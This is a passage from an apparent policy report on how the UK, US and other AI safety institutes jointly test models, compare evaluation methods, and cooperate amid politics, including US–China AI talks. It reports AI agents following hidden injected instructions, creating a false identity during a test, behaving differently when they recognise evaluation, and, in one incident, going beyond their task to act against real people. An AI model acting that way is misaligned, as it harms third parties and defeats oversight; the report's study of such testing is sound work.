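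The reports also contain a small warning about reading such scores too closely. The upgraded Claude solved 36% of UK AISI's apprentice tasks in November, and 46% in December, when it was a reference model for o1 and the set had shrunk from 14 tasks to 13. In the American machine-learning projects it went the other way, from 57% to at most 49%, after US AISI changed the limits on each attempt. (The summary of the o1 report also credits o1 itself with 46% on the apprentice tasks, but this looks like a slip, since the detailed results give 36%.)

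### Finding faults instead of comparing scores

In 2025 the institutes moved towards looking for faults that developers could fix. The main public accounts of this work are those the two companies each published on 12 September 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testing began in May and continued until OpenAI had released both products, in July and August, with meetings roughly once a week. OpenAI also gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, internal policies and versions of the models with some safeguards removed.

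Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes examined several versions of the company's classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to misuse a model, before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers models at every level of protection, from none to full, and was in daily contact with them at critical times.

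None of this clearly amounts to joint testing. CAISI and UK AISI worked on different parts of OpenAI's products. They worked on the same filters at Anthropic, but under separate agreements, and the company mentions no common plan or comparison of results. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions a "successful collaboration with CAISI", but it doesn't explain what the two did together and refers readers to the companies' posts. The institutes may well have exchanged methods every week, but the public record is equally consistent with their having hardly spoken.

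The 2025 accounts give no scores, which is also a loss, because in 2024 readers could see how many tasks a model had solved and compare it with other models. The newer accounts describe what the testers found and how the companies responded, which is probably more useful to the companies but less useful to other readers.

### The promised test of a public model

The UK–US memorandum promised a joint test of a publicly accessible model. The tests of Claude and o1 don't count as that test, since the public couldn't use either model when the institutes tested it.

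In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released to the public. They ran the same three benchmarks, and their experts met weekly to coordinate the work and analyse the results, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The institutes wanted to learn about the testing process rather than about Llama, and they acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to be informative.

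A closer match to the memorandum came in late July 2026, when the AI Security Institute posted a "joint evaluation with CAISI" of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes found that it was behind the leading closed American models. Only two governments took part and the model was public, as the memorandum had described more than two years earlier.

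The two governments have therefore kept this promise at least once, and arguably twice. Both times they chose a model they could download without permission. The Kimi K3 test was also politically easy for CAISI, because assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems is one of its official tasks and the result reflected well on American companies.

Here is how the known exercises compare.

| Exercise | Public when tested? | What the institutes shared |
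|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | No | Plan, advice on methods, joint report; mostly different tasks |
| o1, 2024 | No | The same |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 (with Singapore) | Yes | Plan, tasks and analysis |
| OpenAI's products, 2025 | Partly | Nothing specific on record; different subjects |
| Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Partly | Same subject; no common plan on record |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Yes | A joint evaluation |

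Joint work on unreleased models has been less visible since 2024. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. UK AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By mid-October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

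That month Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute was working with the US government to assess them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but neither side has explained how.

If American testers always go first, a joint test becomes difficult even when both countries eventually get access to the model. Suppose a developer allows three weeks for testing before a release, and the US government uses two of them. The British testers then have one week, and they can't help design tests that have already finished. They could still check the American results, but only if CAISI shares its tasks.

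### Is it worth testing a model just before its release?

Critics can cite UK AISI's own statement that it couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had. Depth of access was also a concern. A forum post about the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet contrasted Anthropic's approach with that of Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

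OpenAI and Anthropic largely accept that continuing work with the institutes can go deeper than a single test before release. OpenAI wrote this in 2025, and Anthropic now gives the institutes models with no safeguards. But the longer and deeper access they describe was mainly for testing safeguards and product security. The institutes may still have very little time to measure what a new model can do.

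The more serious criticism is that the institutes can't stop a release. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the upgraded Claude, and the company went ahead. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called the shortcomings significant and the questions they raised alarming. In Anthropic's defense, a model that solved 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even without safeguards, and the institutes had not publicly advised against the release. Weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable, so releasing a 2026 model despite the same finding would be much harder to defend.

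Defenders reply that a developer can fix a fault without being ordered to. The best-documented case is UK AISI's work with OpenAI. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened its prototypes, and the testers tried again. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. OpenAI doesn't give a date for each fix, but the work began in May on unreleased systems, so it presumably made some of the fixes before release. In one case, Anthropic went further and restructured its safeguards instead of just correcting the fault that testers had found. It doesn't say whether it did this before or after a release.

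CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI corrected them within one business day, the fastest fix on record. CAISI had had early access to the product, but it found the flaws in the version customers were already using. The case is a good example of the value of government testers, but also a reason not to rely on pre-release tests.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, introduced tighter controls and live monitoring, and was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In such a case, a partner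 institute with access to the same models could continue testing while the other repairs its systems.

Another criticism is that the developer can influence what the public learns. The company sees the findings first, and outsiders don't know whether it can ask for changes. In its system card for o1, a document describing the model's risks, OpenAI mentions the institutes' tests but states that it leaves out the results. The companies also chose which examples from 2025 to describe. Nearly all of these end with a fix or an improvement, and it would be surprising if every fault had been resolved.

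There is no public evidence that either company altered the 2024 reports. The institutes published them on government websites and included the poor results on the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude.

The institutes could still limit a developer's influence by agreeing on a publication deadline with it before the test. The developer could ask them to remove dangerous details and trade secrets, and the institutes would state in general terms what they had removed. Having two institutes also helps, since one may be able to publish when the other can't. UK AISI listed the Kimi K3 result weeks after the US administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

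## Making test results comparable across countries

The American and British institutes disagreed about o1's hacking skills mainly because they had given it different tasks. Institutes can also get different results from the same tasks. In their joint test of Llama 3.1 405B in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all used the same school mathematics problems. According to Singapore AISI, the American score was 96.4% and Singapore's was at first 89.9%, which meant nearly three times as many mistakes.

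### Why the same model gets different scores

The three teams had used very similar methods. All of them showed the model eight worked examples before each question and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams chose the same eight examples. They found the causes of the gap only by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. One cause was the limit on the length of an answer. A model that runs out of space halfway through its reasoning gets no marks. The other was the software that picks the final answer out of the text. If the model writes "18 dollars" and the software accepts only "18", a correct answer counts as wrong. After the teams corrected these faults, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the British team.

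The prompt, or the instructions given to the model, made more difference in a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The American team wrote detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7%. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5% in Singapore, where the prompt included four examples, and 73.3% in the UK, where it included none. No team had made a mistake this time. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. Institutes need to agree on which of these they want to measure before they can compare their scores.

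Sampling settings affect test results because a model chooses each piece of text partly at random. The main setting, temperature, controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely continuation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on hacking tasks at several temperatures. On one set of tasks, Model E's average score was about 39% lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest. Model F's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings already ruled out unlikely text. (The report's summary swaps the two models' names, but the detailed results are clear.) An institute that uses one standard temperature for every model could therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

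The model itself may also differ slightly between tests. Companies that host a model sometimes store its weights less precisely to save money, or limit how much text it can read at once, and either can change its answers.

An AI agent's performance also depends on its tools. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, both models usually found another way to run the same commands, and their success rates fell only slightly. But on one set of tasks, Model E used 13 times as much text and Model F used 120 times as much. With a tight limit on text, the models would have failed some of the tasks they completed.

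Faults in the test environment can also make results differ between countries. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for typical error messages found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. If only one of two institutes fixes a fault like this, the model will seem more capable in that institute's results.

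The number of attempts can also change a score a lot. Model F solved 45 of 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and an institute that counts a task as solved if one attempt in ten succeeds would count all 45 as solved.

Translation can change what a question tests. Canadian testers noticed this with a prompt about copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. They judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so there was nothing left to infringe.

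Finally, two institutes that use different graders can give different scores to identical answers. Deciding whether a reply encourages crime takes more judgement than checking a number. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use another AI model to grade the answers.

### When a gap could be chance

Two scores can also differ by luck. If two institutes each draw 100 tasks from a large pool and try each task once with the same model, one might find a success rate of 60% and the other 50%.

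The standard error of a score is roughly how far it typically strays from the score that an unlimited number of tasks would give. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That gives √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points, for the first institute and 5.0 points for the second. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of the squares:

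√(4.9² + 5.0²) ≈ 7 points

The 10-point gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. If the two institutes' methods were equivalent, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the results are compatible with either no difference or a large one.

More tasks would narrow the interval, but slowly. If each institute ran 400 tasks, four times as many, the standard error would halve to 3.5 points and the interval would run from about 3 to 17 points. The institutes would then have good reason to look for a cause.

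Using the same 100 tasks at both institutes makes the comparison more precise without adding tasks. Suppose the model solves 48 of them at both institutes, 12 only at the first, 2 only at the second and 38 at neither. The scores are still 60% and 50%, but the difference can no longer be due to one institute drawing easier tasks. The standard error of the difference falls to √((0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²)/100), or 3.6 points, almost as low as with 400 separate tasks at each institute. The gain depends on how closely the two sets of results agree. If the model had solved 25 tasks only at the first institute and 15 only at the second, the standard error would still be 6.2 points.

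A shared set also lets testers find and read the 14 attempts that came out differently, much as the three institutes did with the mathematics problems. They can then check whether the cause was a length limit, a missing file or the grading.

Neither remedy corrects a systematic fault. If one institute's software cuts off long answers, running 10,000 tasks will only make the wrong score more precise. In the mathematics test, the American institute reported a margin of 0.5 points for its score and the British institute 0.6. Singapore's original score was more than 6 points too low, and no such margin would have revealed the error.

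If institutes share test tasks and the tasks become public, developers may accidentally train on them, and later models will then score well from memory. Two institutes that trust each other can exchange private tasks, but this is harder for a group of ten.

### The International Network and its exercises

Most of the bilateral agreements barely mention testing methods, but their signatories have published much more about these methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States (mission statement, 2024). It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator (UK Government, *Efforts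 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

The Network has published three joint exercises, and the second and third each had two parts.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one test | Mathematics, reading, general questions |
| Early 2025, safeguards | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language |
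| Early 2025, cyber | UK | Mistral Large | English, Japanese, Korean | 40 public hacking tasks and a French set |
| Mid-2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore | One closed, one open-weight | 9 | 156 per language |
| Mid-2025, cyber | UK | Two open-weight | English | 119 hacking tasks |

Members corrected problems from each exercise in the next. In November 2024 the American institute tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the difference. Members concluded that they needed native speakers. For the cyber tests in early 2025, they agreed on the prompts beforehand, which saved the time they had previously spent reconciling results, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across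 Global Languages* (2025). The British institute ran those tests with a temperature of one, a limit of 100 messages and ten attempts per task.

Singapore has had a leading role in all three exercises, but the United States has not. American testers contributed analysis to the cyber tests of early 2025 and are not listed as participants in the mid-2025 exercise, though its testers used CAISI's version of some hacking tasks. The November 2024 exercise is therefore the only one in which American and Singaporean testers both ran tests on the same model. The Network does not seem to have published another exercise of its own since mid-2025.

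### Singapore's multilingual test

In early 2025, Singapore's institute set out to test whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. It started with English prompts from three existing collections. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Institutes in the other participating countries translated them or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The test languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

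The Singaporean team tried out settings and then ran the tests in all ten languages with Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation. A third AI model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the institutes then marked the answers in the languages they knew, using Singapore's written guide, and their marks took precedence over the model's. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on other computing set-ups to see if the results changed.

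Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They report that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but they do not say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. They were weakest against jailbreaking: in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of the answers from at least one model were acceptable. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

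The tests also revealed faults that a score would not have shown. In Malay, one of Singapore's official languages, the models sometimes switched to similar languages, or gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. When asked in Telugu whether one person was another's parent, a model answered in a mixture of Telugu and English, and included where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

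The most useful result for comparing countries was that the AI grader disagreed with people more often in some languages than in others. It disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% in English, Malay, Cantonese and Swahili. If two institutes had relied on this grader alone, one testing in English and the other in Japanese, they might have reported a difference in safety that came only from the grading.

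The AI grader most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user with a lock of hair from a named man asked if it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical issues but explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

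Some human graders changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had few graders to check each other. The human graders also seem to have seen the AI grader's verdicts while they worked, since they later asked Singapore to keep human and AI grading separate. If those verdicts influenced them, the true rate of disagreement between the human graders and the AI grader was higher than the published one.

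### Testing agents

Singapore's next test, in mid-2025, evaluated the actions of AI agents rather than models' answers. An agent that leaks a password has caused harm even if its final message is polite, so the graders had to review every step it took. The Singaporean team gave each agent tasks and a choice of simulated tools, such as one for sending email. The other institutes helped translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools into eight languages, with Hindi replacing Malay and Cantonese.

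There were three kinds of tasks. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent had to refuse. In the second, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the hidden instruction, but failed if it refused the user's request. In the third, the task was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

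The larger, closed model passed 46% of its tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. Both figures are far below those for chat, but the models and tasks were different, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Human and AI graders also seemed to disagree more. Depending on the language, disagreement ranged from 15% to 36% for one AI grader and from 23% to 41% for the other. In one task, the user wanted to move money out of stolen accounts, and both AI graders classified the request as harmless.

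Differences in scores between languages are hard to interpret. The larger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of tasks had been unrelated, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, which should reduce the error, but each model ran each task only once. Even the English score is slightly uncertain, because the chapter on French gives it as 60%, possibly because that figure excludes cases that graders couldn't classify.

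The Canadian team that studied Farsi also found that a model can score higher because it is less competent. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed much more often to use their tools. The team concluded that the models were worse at following the malicious instructions, not more cautious, and predicted that they would become less safe in Farsi as they improved. A government that saw only the pass rate could conclude that the models were more cautious in Farsi.

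Combining different kinds of task in one score hides differences between languages. On privacy tasks with a hidden instruction, the larger model passed 92% of the time in French and 84% in English, but it was better in English at refusing harmful requests about fraud. The French institute therefore recommended reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

Some agents also noticed that they were in a test. One created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if the tools had looked real. A fair comparison therefore needs realistic tools. Simulated tools can also cause errors. The exercise's imitation of GitHub, a code-sharing site, didn't accept some standard search terms, so agents that knew the real site made mistakes.

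The cyber tests had clearer results because the agent either found the hidden flag or didn't. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran them, varying one setting at a time. The choice of task set mattered far more than any setting. Model E solved about 68% of tasks in the easier set and 11% in the harder one, while Model F solved 57% and 8%. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. Going from five attempts per task to ten didn't reduce the uncertainty much, because repeated attempts average out chance differences in how the model does on each task, but not the effect of which tasks were chosen.

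### A test by Singapore and Korea

At least one public exercise involved only Singapore and Korea. On 19 January 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute announced in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) that it had completed a test of data leaks by AI agents with Korea's institute. A longer report followed in June. The agents did 12 routine jobs, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, without anyone attacking them. The testers looked for five types of mistake, including sending internal information to outsiders.

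The Singapore AI Safety Institute's longer report (2026) explains that the two institutes agreed on the main features of the agent but each used its own test environment. This is a good compromise because a shared design makes the results comparable, and separate environments reduce the risk that one fault affects both sets of results. None of the three agents did every job correctly and safely. Agents often finished a job but mishandled data along the way, for instance by opening records they didn't need. A test that checked only the finished work would have missed this.

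Scores from 12 tasks are very imprecise, but a small exercise lets testers read every step and write separate grading rules for each task. This was recommended in the mid-2025 exercise but would have been difficult there, with 156 tasks in nine languages.

The report that Singapore and Japan released on 11 February 2025 was part of the Network's work rather than a separate two-country test, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. The United States and Singapore planned in June 2024 to explore cooperation on testing, but they do not appear to have published a test of their own.

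### What the guidance of July 2026 settles

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on method, *Best Practice*, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which software or an AI model marks the answers, and is mainly for independent organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Much of it builds on NIST's AI 800-2, but it also refers readers to IMDA's guide to testing applications and recommends Singapore's Moonshot alongside Britain's Inspect.

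Under the guidance, testers comparing models should always use the same criteria and graders, and should check any AI grader against human judgement on a representative sample. They should run each task several times and report the uncertainty. They should also keep full records of the model's answers, the temperature setting, the company hosting the model and whether the model's safeguards were on. Such records would have made the November 2024 gap much easier to explain.

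The guidance leaves testers a choice about prompts. They should use the same prompts for every model if they want to compare prompts, but may adapt them to each model if they want to know its best performance. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still report scores as far apart as the 73% and 83% that the British and American institutes reported on the same reading test in 2024, though readers would at least be able to see why the scores differed.

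Testers need separate tasks for adjusting their prompts and for the final score, because otherwise they would fit the prompts to the questions being scored. The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final score. This is sensible for a large set but makes scores from a small one less precise. If the two institutes in the invented example kept 25 of their 100 tasks for the final score, the standard error of the difference would rise from 7 points to 14. The guidance does add that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage.

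The guidance sets no minimum number of tasks or attempts and no limit on disagreement between human and AI graders, so an AI grader that differs from people on 19% of Japanese answers might satisfy one institute and not another. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, write new tests, or test agents or safeguards. Much of the institutes' current joint work falls in these areas, including Singapore's test with Korea and the British and American work with Anthropic.

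Individual members have addressed some of the gaps. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute wrote about testing on a small budget, the Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible except dangerous details, and Singapore wrote about testing complete applications as well as the models inside them. These are the members' own views and do not show that the whole Network agrees.

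### Do common methods come too late?

Developers can release several models in the time it takes ten governments to agree on how to run a test. In November 2024 the Network used tests that its members already considered too easy. It tested agents in mid-2025, but a year later its guidance still mostly covered question-and-answer tests and left agents for later. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) describes a preliminary report by a UN scientific panel that also found no solid frameworks for evaluating several agents at once.

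Testing procedures outlast particular sets of tasks. A set of hacking tasks becomes useless once every good model can solve all of them, but testers will still need to record their settings, keep some tasks back for the final score and report the uncertainty. The formula for the standard error is the same however capable the model is. The institutes have also applied what they learned from earlier rounds. They agreed on prompts in early 2025 in response to the failures of 2024, and hid the grading verdicts in mid-2025 in response to complaints about the previous round.

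This reply is convincing for statistics and record-keeping, but weaker for grading, where a method that worked for chat worked poorly for agents. The graders needed new definitions of success and had to read much longer records, and they still disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Advice about settings may also become outdated. Seah and colleagues warned that their finding about text limits might not apply to more capable models, which could make better use of the extra space.

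A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model does this when two institutes run the same test, their scores will agree but both will be wrong, however carefully the institutes follow the procedure. The guidance asks testers to report any sign in the model's answers that it recognised the test, but acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it and that measuring this is still a research problem.

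The Network could test how well its methods carry over by repeating the November 2024 exercise with a new model and unfamiliar tasks. Each institute would follow the guidance without seeing the others' work until all the scores were in. Scores within a point or two of each other, before anyone had corrected any code, would show that some of what the institutes learned applies to a new model. A gap of six points, as in 2024, would suggest that they still depend on finding each other's mistakes afterwards.

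## How political change and rivalry affect cooperation

When Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025, the AI safety agreements that Joe Biden's administration had made with other countries were less than two years old. They had little or no legal force, so Trump could have dropped them with almost no legal consequences. On his first day he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had set out much of the government's early work on safety.

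### What survived the change of president

| Commitment under Biden | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Kept, with a new name and changed tasks |
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Renegotiated |
| UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | Apparently still in use; the institutes have worked together since |
| Second crosswalk with Singapore, planned in June 2024 | Published in May 2025 |
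| Cooperation with Singapore on testing, June 2024 | No known test by the two countries alone |
| International Network, November 2024 | A smaller American part in the tests, but continued use of NIST's methods |
| Official AI talks with China, May 2024 | None until 2026 |

Most of what survived was technical work that NIST's staff could continue without the president's help. A crosswalk costs little, regulates nobody and may help American companies abroad, so the new administration had no reason to stop it. The work may also have been nearly finished when Trump took office. Talks with China, which needed political approval at every step, lapsed.

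Being informal probably helped the agreements survive. Nobody had to publicly defend the memorandum with the UK, so the two institutes could carry on. The disadvantage is that when a government stops mentioning a promise, it is hard to tell whether its officials are quietly keeping it or have forgotten it.

The UK and Canada began their partnership under Rishi Sunak and Justin Trudeau and explicitly renewed it under Andy Burnham and Mark Carney, after the UK had also changed its governing party. A change of leader evidently need not end this kind of cooperation, though neither Burnham nor Carney was as hostile to AI regulation as Trump.

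### The technology prosperity deals

In 2025 the Trump administration signed its own agreements, called Technology Prosperity Deals, with the UK on 18 September, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. All three are non-binding memoranda that cover AI and other technologies, such as quantum computing.

Each deal supports a partnership between CAISI and the other country's institute to work on good practice in measurement and standards for AI models, and on understanding what the most advanced models can do. The British deal also provides for exchanging talent. Unlike the 2024 memorandum, it does not promise a joint test, so it is harder to tell whether the institutes have kept to it. But these clauses show that an administration hostile to "safety" as a slogan still wanted partners for testing.

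The British deal was more vulnerable than the 2024 memorandum because it was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade deal. In December 2025 the United States suspended the British deal out of frustration with the trade talks, including over British food rules and the UK's tax on digital services. It is unclear whether the two governments have formally revived it. The Japanese and Korean deals were not part of that dispute, but it is also unclear how much the institutes have done under them.

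The suspension did not stop British and American testers from evaluating Kimi K3 together in July 2026. One likely reason is that the 2024 memorandum already covered such work and did not depend on trade. Including testing in a larger deal can draw a president's attention to it, but it also means that a dispute over food can delay work on AI.

### Britain and the "middle powers"

In April 2026, four months after the suspension, Liz Kendall announced that the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. These countries have their own skills and markets but are too small to set the terms alone. Kendall wanted them to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate.

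She also insisted that this would not weaken the UK's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, Reuters reported. She had practical reasons to be careful, because five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and UK AISI needs American developers' consent to test most of the leading models before release.

The agreements that the UK, Canada, Australia and Korea signed among themselves in 2026 could replace American cooperation or add to it. One sign of replacement is that the renewed agreement between the UK and Canada, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer published it, does not mention the US institute, while the first included research with it. The timing also fits, because the renewal came only weeks after the White House tried to delay UK AISI's access to new American models.

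There is better evidence that the agreements add to cooperation with the United States. The renewed partnership uses Five Eyes channels, which include the United States. According to its text, the UK and Canada also used the Five Eyes cyber partnership in June 2026 to urge organisations to act on AI-enabled cyber risks. UK AISI was still working with the US government on new models in October 2026.

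None of the agreements can replace access to American models. If American companies stopped supplying UK AISI, the middle powers would still have good testers and shared methods, but few leading models to test before release. For now, the agreements seem to supplement cooperation with the United States, and they would also be useful as insurance if it weakened. A joint British and Canadian test of an unreleased American model, without CAISI, would be a much stronger sign that the two countries were learning to manage without the United States.

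### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have no comparable partnership between institutes. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. US officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either government, since neither was openly planning to give that decision to a machine. They also cannot inspect each other's command systems to verify compliance. But officials in both countries can at least cite the statement if a colleague proposes automating the decision.

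The official talks did not continue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official conversation on the subject. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). But Stan (2026) pointed out before the leaders' next meeting, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that they had signed nothing on AI in Beijing.

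The next meeting, in September, produced more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held what China's commerce ministry counts as the first session of a new AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

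Bessent and He lead their countries' trade negotiations, whereas diplomats and science officials ran the 2024 talks. Fudan University, in Shanghai, sensibly attributes the change to the trade teams already meeting often, and predicts that the talks will lean towards trade-related subjects such as export controls. The AI dialogue could therefore suffer the same fate as the British prosperity deal if the trade negotiations go badly. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

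### How the two governments describe it

The American and Chinese announcements of September agree on the basic facts but describe the agreement in different words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to use that term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers only to "artificial intelligence". The difference in name seems to have no practical effect.

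They differ more seriously about its purpose. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

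China also wants the dialogue to be part of a wider effort to govern AI globally. When a journalist asked whether a two-country dialogue was enough for that, the foreign ministry's spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). A month later Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called for China and the United States to discuss rules and standards that could apply globally (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

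The American approach began with warnings about specific incidents. *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, cites press reports that the September agreement was closer to this approach than to China's wider plans. That seems right, since warnings were the only practical measure in the agreement. China has meanwhile pursued those plans elsewhere. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

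By November, American officials were describing a broader agenda. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to the technical institutes' work, though exchanging practice involves much less cooperation than testing a model together.

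Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would extend the nuclear statement of 2024 to many more decisions, but its effect depends on what counts as "major" and how much a human has to do, since a commander with ten seconds to approve a machine's plan would be only barely involved.

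Trump said the two countries would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details about their contents or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account, while the White House had not yet published one. Until it does, the main evidence for Bessent's military agreement is what he told a television interviewer.

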